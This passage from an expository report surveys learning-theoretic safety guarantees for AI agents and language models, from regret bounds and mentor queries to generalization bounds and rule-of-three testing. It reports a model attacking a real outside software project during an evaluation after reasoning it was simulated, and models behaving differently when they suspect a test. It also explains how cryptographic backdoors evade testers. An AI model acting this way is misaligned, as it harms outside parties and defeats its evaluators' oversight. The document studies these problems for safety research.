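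Bounds that depend on the number of states still hold, but they are useless here because the terminal has 2⁴⁰ states. The game can be described with only 80 states, which track how many digits the agent has typed and whether all of them were right. This doesn't help, because the agent doesn't know the password and so can't tell which of these states it is in. Kosoy notes that Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo, who study environments of this kind, avoid the problem by assuming that random actions have a good chance of reaching every state, but that assumption excludes the password game.

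The task is difficult because the agent gets no feedback along the way. If the terminal cleared the screen after the first wrong digit, the agent would need at most 860 keypresses, even though the rules would be about as simple.

### Separating structure from random detail

Kosoy's proposed repair relies on regret not including losses from chance within a hypothesis. It would replace the 1.1 trillion hypotheses, each with one password, with a single hypothesis in which the terminal draws its password at random. The reference policy then has to guess too, so an agent that tries every password in turn has zero regret, even though it will almost certainly still be locked out after a million steps.

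Applying this idea to other environments requires a rule for deciding what counts as chance. Kosoy takes one from algorithmic statistics, which describes an environment as a program together with input data, where the program halts on every input and the total length is close to the shortest possible. The length of the shortest such program is the environment's *sophistication*, which measures its learnable structure. The remaining bits are random detail. In the example, the rules go into the program and the password goes into the data. A random password has no shorter description, so moving it into the data barely changes the total length. But the data can't list a million-digit password copied from the binary digits of π, because a short program can compute those digits and listing them would make the description much longer than necessary.

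Kosoy hopes for a bound in which the structured and random bits appear separately. In a guarantee that holds for every password, the 40 random bits would still have to contribute a factor of about 2⁴⁰, but the structured bits might contribute much less.

Kosoy notes that choosing how much longer than the shortest description to allow may require care. Too generous a limit could treat structure as randomness. For example, a program that runs any other program for up to a trillion steps and then stops is fairly short, and it halts on every input. If the limit admits this program, almost any learnable rule can be fed to it as data. The rule would then count as random detail, and the bound would again be useless.

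Even if the repair works, it only lowers the standard. To get into the terminal in a reasonable time, the agent still needs someone who knows the password.

### Planning when mistakes are permanent

A learner with the right hypotheses and a sensible prior still has to work out what to do. If there are no traps, it can use posterior sampling, the method that Kosoy's delegating agent adapts. According to *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, posterior sampling approaches the best average performance in polynomial time (the computation grows as a fixed power of the problem's size) if the hypotheses are an explicit list of Markov decision processes. But a learner that uses it in an environment with traps will almost certainly walk into any trap eventually.

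Suppose a patient has one of 100 equally likely diseases. Each disease has its own treatment, which cures that disease but kills a patient with any other. A doctor has time for seven tests, and the disease completely determines the result of each. A doctor using posterior sampling would pick a disease at random and treat it, with a 1% chance of success. Seven well-chosen tests can distinguish up to 128 diseases, so the best plan might always cure the patient. If the treatments were harmless, the doctor could try them one after another, and the choice of tests would hardly matter in the long run.

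Finding the best plan is the hard part, because deciding whether a given number of tests is enough to identify every disease is NP-hard in general. A plan that fails to distinguish even two diseases loses at least one patient in 100, so an efficient planner that always came within less than one percentage point of the best cure rate could answer this question. With N equally likely diseases, the margin is 1/N. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* similarly reports that guaranteeing an error below some constant divided by the number of hypotheses is NP-hard, even when every hypothesis is deterministic.

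The problem is hard even when there are few enough hypotheses to write out, but not when there is a fixed number of them, such as ten. With ten deterministic hypotheses and 1,000 visible states, there are about a million combinations of a state and a set of hypotheses that still fit the data, so a planner can check them all. With 100 hypotheses, there are about 10³⁰ such sets.

This limit also doesn't rule out an efficient planner that always comes within, say, 5% of the best result when the list is long. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats finding such planners as an open problem, along with the question of whether computing the exact optimum is even harder than NP-hardness implies.

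Kosoy's delegating agent avoids the computation by asking for help. It solves each hypothesis separately and never plans which tests to run. In the medical example, it might draw the seventeenth disease, notice that the mentor would never give the treatment for it under the other 99 hypotheses, and let the mentor choose. The mentor makes up for the agent's limited computing power as well as its missing knowledge.

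### From an ideal learner to one that runs

A regret bound applies to the exact policy in the theorem, so an approximation of that policy needs its own bound. Without traps, a close approximation will often perform almost as well. If it departs from the ideal policy on 0.1% of steps, and each departure loses at most 50 steps' worth of reward, it loses at most 5% of the total. In an environment with traps, however, a single departure may be enough to ruin the run, and the chance of at least one departure over 1,000 steps is 63%.

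A guarantee can also fail when beliefs are only nearly correct. Suppose a program saves time by keeping only the ten hypotheses with the most weight, which together have 99.9% of the total. Its predictions barely change on average, but if it drops the true hypothesis, agreement among the ten it keeps no longer shows that the mentor would take an action. Kosoy's regret bound includes a term for the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, but it doesn't cover a shortcut that someone adds later.

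A guarantee is easier to transfer to another learner when its theorem assumes a property of the learner instead of a particular algorithm. Plaut and colleagues' method for avoiding catastrophes works with any learner that makes a limited number of mistakes about the mentor's actions. An engineer can therefore replace a slow learner with a faster one, as long as someone proves a similar limit on the replacement's mistakes.

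Some researchers are looking for efficient algorithms with proven guarantees. *Stringological Sequence Prediction I* calls the gap between theory and practically relevant algorithms the most serious criticism of Kosoy's agenda. It presents fast, memory-efficient predictors whose number of mistakes depends on how simple the sequence is. One measure of simplicity is the size of the smallest *straight-line program*, a list of instructions that each join two earlier pieces of the sequence. Doubling a single symbol 40 times produces about 1.1 trillion symbols, so a very long but repetitive sequence can still count as simple. These algorithms only predict and don't choose actions, so traps and password games do not arise.

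For agents that act, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* looks for ways to describe a large environment as a combination of small parts. For example, forty independent switches have 2⁴⁰ joint states but can be described as forty parts with two states each. In one proposed language for such descriptions, a program given the correct description can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the description's length. Kosoy still lists regret bounds for an agent that has to learn the description as future work.

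## Checking the assumptions for trained neural networks

The theorems compared above are about learners designed on paper. A large language model is instead trained by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to billions of numbers (the network's parameters) to reduce its prediction errors. This process does not keep a list of hypotheses or call a mentor when those hypotheses disagree. A proof about a designed agent therefore applies to a trained network only if the network happens to behave like that agent, and the situations and people it encounters meet the theorem's conditions.

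### Does deep learning already have a regret bound?

Kosoy thinks the theory covers trained networks, because any algorithm that truly counts as reinforcement learning must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the long run, relative to some natural prior. This would include deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, although researchers don't yet know how to describe its prior or how fast its regret falls. As a possible starting point, Kosoy cites a proof by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that a three-layer network can learn anything that a similar network with smooth enough components can express.

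This may be right, but we can predict very little from a bound relative to an unknown prior. A Bayesian guarantee weakens as the prior weight of the true environment shrinks. If that weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a Bayesian regret of one unit allows a regret of about 10³⁰ units in the true environment. Without the word "natural", the claim would be trivially true, because every policy is optimal under a prior that puts all its weight on an environment that rewards exactly what the policy does.

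Kosoy starts from a property that would make a system safe and looks for an algorithm that provably has it. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like learning algorithms, prefers to take the algorithms that people are likely to use and ask how each could go wrong.

Byrnes doubts that regret proofs for powerful systems will look like the existing ones, which never mention the failures that worry safety researchers. Suppose a system's goal refers to concepts that the system later replaces as it learns more about the world, and its performance then collapses unless it has a special component for carrying the goal over. A regret bound can hold only for systems with that component, and its proof has to explain why the component works. Byrnes makes a similar point about a system that might seize control of its own off-switch. A good enough regret bound would rule this out, because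 seizing the switch would score badly, but Byrnes suspects that proving the bound would still require solving the hard part of the problem.

The two positions are compatible. If somebody proved a regret bound for a powerful system and the objective were right, Kosoy would not need a separate theory of the system's inner goals. Byrnes asks whether anyone can prove such a bound for an algorithm that is capable enough to matter. Byrnes's order of work has a practical advantage for language models, since the algorithm already exists and researchers can experiment on it.

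### How closely networks imitate Bayesian prediction

A network could predict as a Bayesian would without containing anything that looks like a list of hypotheses. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) constructs a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that approximates the Bayesian's predictions for one standard problem, fitting smooth curves to noisy data. This shows that suitable parameters exist, but training might not find them.

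*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tests what training finds. Small transformers learn to predict sequences of symbols from random sources. Every training sequence comes from a source with new odds, so a network can learn only what the sources have in common. The experimenters know the family of sources and the prior, so they can compute the exact Bayesian prediction and compare the network's prediction with it.

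In the simplest case, the sources are biased coins. One network trained on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias. A Bayesian who knows that only two biases are possible should save 2.290 bits over 256 predictions compared with one who doesn't, and the first network saved 2.293 bits compared with the second.

A harder source has 16 symbols that each stand for a hidden pair of simpler ones, and the code changes with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, a Bayesian who knows that such a code exists loses 0.038 bits per symbol compared with someone who knows the source exactly. A Bayesian who ignores the code loses 0.124 bits. Networks with two layers lost 0.134 and 0.143 bits, so they hardly benefited from the hidden structure. Networks with eight layers and more training lost only 0.040 bits.

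This comparison is impossible for a commercial language model because nobody knows the right prior for human text. Researchers can still test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested one such requirement on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. If a Bayesian gives answer A a 60% chance, the next observation may raise or lower that probability, but its expected value after the observation must still be 60%. Kim and colleagues had the model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers, which a Bayesian's would not do, and then settled. Giving the model five previously sampled answers at the start removed most of the drift.

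Earlier work by Falck and colleagues found violations of the same requirement on artificial tasks and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) is more encouraging. It finds that, across five model families, larger and more capable models revise their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem when they see new evidence. But consistency is a weak test, because a model that always gave answer A a probability of 100% would pass it even if A were wrong.

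The larger problem is that several of the safety theorems need more than good Bayesian predictions. The guardrail described earlier, for example, uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it keeps. A network that imitated the Bayesian perfectly would output only the weighted average, which isn't enough to determine the highest estimate. The cautious imitator and Kosoy's delegating agent also depend on disagreements among hypotheses, which averaging hides. To use these guarantees, an engineer would have to recover the separate hypotheses from inside the network, or train several networks and hope that one of them is close enough to the truth.

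### Guarantees from short descriptions

Another kind of guarantee applies to trained networks without assuming that they are Bayesian. It limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, using the length of the shortest known description of the model. For errors between 0 and 1, a simple version is

$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{error on training data}+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

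where L is the length of the description in bits, n is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. There are few short descriptions, so it would be an unlikely coincidence for a model with one of them to fit many examples and then do badly on new ones from the same source.

The formula amounts to a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit. As *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains, such bounds depend on how likely the learned function is under a prior, not on how many functions the network could represent. This makes Kosoy's position more plausible, because an enormous hypothesis class doesn't necessarily rule out a useful guarantee. But it doesn't supply the missing prior, because the analyst chooses the prior in this formula, and the bound holds regardless of which functions gradient descent tends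 to find.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies a refined version to safety judges, which are models that label a chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe. The method adjusts an existing judge to new examples, so the description has to cover only the adjustment. The paper's most compact adjustment to a 32-layer judge uses one two-bit number per layer and a single 16-bit scale shared by all layers, for a total of 80 bits. Storing a separate scale for each layer would take 576 bits. LoRA, a common way of adjusting language models, needed at least 800,000 bits on the largest dataset. The table gives the square-root term of the simple formula for these lengths, at 95% confidence.

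| Length of the description | Added to the error, 792 examples | Added to the error, 300,567 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 576 bits | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 800,000 bits | more than 1 | 0.96 |

An error can't exceed 1, so the last row guarantees almost nothing. On the larger dataset, Lamb and colleagues guarantee an error of at most 17% to 23% for five compact judges of up to 8 billion parameters. The LoRA versions had test errors 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower but no guarantee, so a developer who insisted on one would have to deploy the less accurate judge.

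Average loss, in nats, measures a language model's basic skill, which is predicting the next token (a word or word fragment). A loss of x nats means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eˣ equally likely tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats, so any guaranteed loss below that is informative. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) works through a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter and three bits to describe each parameter. The bound adds about 1.8 nats to a training loss of about 2, which guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 nats. This is equivalent to choosing among about 45 tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss.

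The best current bounds come from a much shorter description. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe how to retrain a model instead of listing its parameters:

1. A teacher network learns from real text.
2. A student network generates candidate texts, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce.
3. The teacher's probabilities determine which candidate the student trains on, and the description records only the number of that candidate.
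4. The steps repeat, and anyone who has the recorded numbers can rebuild the student exactly.

Recording a choice takes few bits when the student and the teacher already agree. The whole description takes roughly one bit per parameter, and less for larger models. If the other numbers in the 2025 example stay the same, one bit per parameter reduces the addition from 1.8 nats to about 0.7. The guarantee covers the student, which is a close copy of the teacher but not the same model.

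Developers usually train language models further by reinforcement learning, and this stage now has guarantees too. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound how often a model solves tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding exercises with tests. They train a teacher model without restrictions on its changes, then transfer its skill to a student model whose changes from the original model have a very short description. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's accuracy in four subject areas, and within 6–11% of the student's actual accuracy.

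### What a low prediction loss leaves open

None of this is close to a safety guarantee. In the example that adds 0.7 nats, a network could satisfy the bound while putting half of its probability, at every step, on tokens that never occur in real text. Real models predict far better than that, but the evidence comes from testing them.

A network can predict almost as well as the Bayesian predictor and still be very likely to write a forbidden token in a long text. Feder and Urbanke report that their largest networks come within 0.01 bits per token of the Bayesian predictor. A network would lose only that much if it moved 0.7% of its probability at each step from sensible tokens to a forbidden one. But if it generated 1,000 tokens, it would use the forbidden token at least once with a probability of 99.9%. Training on prediction measures how much probability the network gives to what people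 wrote, so it barely penalizes the network for giving a little probability to things that nobody would write.

The 2025 theorem, which Qiu and colleagues also use, concerns new tokens in contexts that appeared in the training text. But a model that acts as an agent creates its own contexts, and one strange step can lead to a situation unlike anything in that text. Average loss also gives rare contexts almost no weight. If a model's loss were 20 nats higher in a context that comes up once in ten million tokens, and unchanged elsewhere, its average loss would rise by 0.000002 nats.

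The bound by Zhu and colleagues is closer to what people care about, because it concerns finished answers the model produced itself. But an answer counts as correct whenever the checking program accepts it, so a coding model that passed the tests without solving the exercise would get full credit. A guarantee of, say, 80% accuracy also doesn't limit how much harm the other 20% of answers could do.

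### What 10,000 clean tests prove

A developer who can test a finished model on new cases can get a simpler guarantee that doesn't depend on how the model learned. Suppose the model fails independently with probability p on each run. The chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n runs without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this bound the *rule of three*.

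After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. To lower that limit to one failure in a million, the developer would need three million clean runs. For a 95% chance of no failure at all in a million later uses, the rate has to be below about 5 in 100 million, which requires 58 million clean runs. In general, these odds require about 58 clean runs for every later use.

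For common failures, testing takes less work than compression. Zhu and colleagues note that evaluating the model on labelled examples not used to choose it removes the term for the model's description length from the bound. With 4,096 new examples, a standard formula gives a margin of about two percentage points, compared with 6–11% in their main result. Compression bounds are more useful when labelled data are too scarce to set any aside.

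Both methods need the test cases to come from the same distribution as the cases in deployment. Lamb and colleagues say that the guarantee for their judges no longer applies if the developer changes the chatbot, its instructions, the way it samples its answers, or the mix of users' requests. A company that updates its chatbot every month would have to recompute the guarantee each time. Engineers can in principle check this condition by logging real requests and drawing the tests from the logs.

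### When a model suspects that it is in a test

Drawing tests from real requests is not enough if the model can tell that they are tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the institute's tests of models before their release. In tests of an early version of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

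This weakens the assumption that test runs and real runs are draws from the same distribution. A model's behaviour can depend on anything in its context, including signs that it is being evaluated. Suppose a developer sees no failures in 10,000 runs, but in 9,600 of them the model considered that it might be in a test. If it might behave differently when the thought doesn't arise, only the other 400 runs are evidence about that case. The rule of three then allows a failure rate of up to 0.75%, or 7,500 failures in a million uses, compared with 300 if all 10,000 runs counted. Even those 400 runs may be unreliable evidence, since a model could detect a test without mentioning it.

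The size of the problem depends on how often models also suspect a test in real use. If a model suspected a test in 96% of real conversations too, the tests would be representative, though that would not be reassuring. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a case where the suspicion was wrong. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project that belonged to real people outside the test. In replays of the incident, the model often reasoned that these people were part of a simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. A clean result from a model that suspects a test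 is harder to interpret than a failure.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Someone who wants a model to fail might plant a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the input switches on. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if standard cryptography is secure, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester will find by trying inputs.

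The construction uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The planted code checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If so, the network gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. The attacker can turn an ordinary input into a trigger with small changes. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find a trigger, which is as hard as breaking the cryptography. Running more clean tests would not help, because the attacker's inputs don't come from the distribution that the tester samples.

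Inspecting the network may not help either. For one simple type of learning, Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a backdoor from testers who could see the entire network and its training data. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, describes a more general obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's parameters this way, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

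These results concern networks that someone deliberately altered, and they don't establish that ordinary training produces anything similar. They also give one reason to prefer guarantees about the learning process. An auditor who could verify that the developer followed the training procedure in the theorem could rule out a signature check that an attacker added by hand. The auditor would need access to the training run, and the theorem would still have to hold for that procedure.

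### Can anyone check the mentor?

The guarantees for agents with proven defences against traps also depend on assumptions about a human mentor. The strictest is in Kosoy's theorem, which assumes that the mentor never takes an unsafe action in any state. People can observe the mentor's record, but they can't directly observe whether this assumption holds. Whether an action is unsafe depends on the best reward still obtainable after it, and people use the agent partly because they don't know what that reward is.

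The rule of three also applies to a mentor's record of past decisions. In the worked example for Kosoy's agent, with ten hypotheses, the bound allowed up to 5.9 million queries. If the mentor made a fatal choice once in a million queries, the chance of at least one fatal choice in 5.9 million queries would be 99.7%. To be confident of a 95% chance of none, the agent's owner would need a record of about 345 million mentor decisions, none of them fatal, which would take more than 650 years to collect at one decision a minute around the clock.

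Such a record would not be representative, because the agent asks for help mostly in unusual situations. A fair test would present mentors with the situations the agent actually asks about, perhaps in a simulator, and count their mistakes. This is feasible for flying or surgery, where realistic simulators exist, but it only measures mistakes that somebody can recognize afterwards.

Plaut's agent tolerates an imperfect mentor if the mentor's policy belongs to a simple enough class. One measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, point to a proof that no efficient algorithm can even approximate this number in general, under a standard assumption about computational hardness. They treat a model's safe responses as the class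 to be learned and conclude that nobody, including attackers, can efficiently predict how many mistakes the model will make on restricted requests.

The obstacle is less serious for Plaut's theorem than it sounds, because the theorem needs only an upper limit on the Littlestone dimension. For a finite class, the dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of policies, so a class of a million policies has a dimension below 20. It is harder to establish that the class contains a real person's policy.

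Automated judges could do some of the human mentor's work, and their mistakes are easier to count. But the guaranteed error of 17% to 23% combines two kinds of mistake, approving unsafe actions and rejecting safe ones. If only 1% of an agent's proposed actions were unsafe, a judge that approved everything would have an error of just 1%. A developer would need a separate bound on the share of unsafe actions that the judge misses, which would require collecting many examples of unsafe actions.

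### Can a network recognize the unfamiliar?

Plaut's agent must also know how far its situation is from those in which it has seen the mentor act, and local generalization requires this distance to reflect the danger of copying the mentor's action from one situation in another. An engineer could test part of this condition by choosing random pairs of situations that a network represents as close together and asking experts whether the right action in one would be acceptable in the other. Even if the experts found no dangerous mismatch in 10,000 pairs, the rate of such mismatches could still be as high as about three in 10,000 (the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three), while the theorem requires that there be none.

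An agent would also need some signal that an input is new, and a network's own predictions may not provide one. In another experiment by Feder and Urbanke, a transformer had learned to predict sources in which every symbol stands for a pair, and the two halves of the pair change independently. The researchers then shuffled the symbols, which broke this pattern, and gave the network no indication of the change. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes the old pattern should end up losing about 2.237 bits per symbol, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the network's loss was 2.309 bits per symbol, and the Bayesian predictor's was 2.299 on the same sequences. The network kept predicting as if the old pattern held, which is how the theory predicts a Bayesian will fail when its hypothesis class doesn't contain the truth.

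An alarm based on surprise might have missed this failure. The Bayesian predictor learns how often each half of a pair follows its own previous value, and treats the two halves as independent. In the long run, its average loss then equals the loss expected under its own probabilities. The shuffled source looks like a noisy member of the familiar family. An alarm that compared the two losses would not go off, even though the predictor's loss was more than two bits per symbol higher than a better model could achieve.

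A second test changed the source 256 symbols into a sequence, giving both halves of the pair new odds. The network had not been trained on such changes, so it kept mixing the old evidence with the new. After 1,024 symbols, its loss was still 0.350 bits per symbol higher than it would have been without the change; the predicted increase was 0.345. An agent that had recognized the change could have discarded its old observations and started again.

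These are tiny networks and artificial sources, and a large model may have learned from varied text that rules sometimes change. But recognizing a situation doesn't guarantee acting on it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A researcher who only asked the model questions would have concluded that it understood the danger. Researchers therefore have to measure whether an agent that is supposed to stop and ask for help actually stops.

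### Two attempts to narrow the gap

The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems that starts from the learning process, calls for guarantees about agents that can run on the largest computers now in use, instead of idealized learners that no computer can run. One of its questions extends Kosoy's search for a language for describing environments in which planning is efficient, by requiring that computing the Bayesian regret be efficient too.

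Other questions on the list concern the difference between average and worst-case performance. Some training methods come with an argument that the system will be honest in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is 0.1%, a million decisions may include 1,000 dishonest ones, and one of those could be disastrous. UK AISI suggests looking for ways to apply such methods to proposed actions before the system carries them out. It also asks whether a system could refuse to act on uncertain cases and still have bounded regret. Refusing would resemble the queries that Kosoy's and Plaut's agents make, with the difficulty that the system gets no training on the cases it refuses. According to the list, most explanations of why language models fail on unfamiliar inputs are devised after the fact and could not have predicted the failures.

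ARC is trying to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to appear in tests. Its researchers want to calculate a network's average behaviour from its parameters, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For example, suppose someone wants to know what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, checks 1,000 of them, and finds that 520 do. Sampling would give an estimate of 52%. ARC's kind of estimator starts from an argument that the share should be about half, and corrects that estimate only for the numbers checked, which gives 50.000002%. For a network, the starting argument would have to come from its parameters.

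ARC has an algorithm that does this for simple networks with random parameters and estimates their average output more efficiently than sampling. Trained networks are not random, so ARC plans to watch the training process, record each piece of structure as it forms, and use those records to improve the estimate. This is also its proposed answer to scrambled parameters, since the structure should be visible as it forms, even if something later hides it. In the full plan, developers would estimate the probability that a model causes a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The plan loses the main advantage of learning-theoretic guarantees, which is that nobody has to look inside the system. Its estimates also rest on plausible arguments that don't have to be proofs.

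Much of the plan is still missing. According to an overview by one of its researchers, ARC has spent little time on what a model's outputs should be judged against, or on realistic inputs such as the requests people send to a chatbot. It also doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate. The researcher writes that good toy examples would be a huge win, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".
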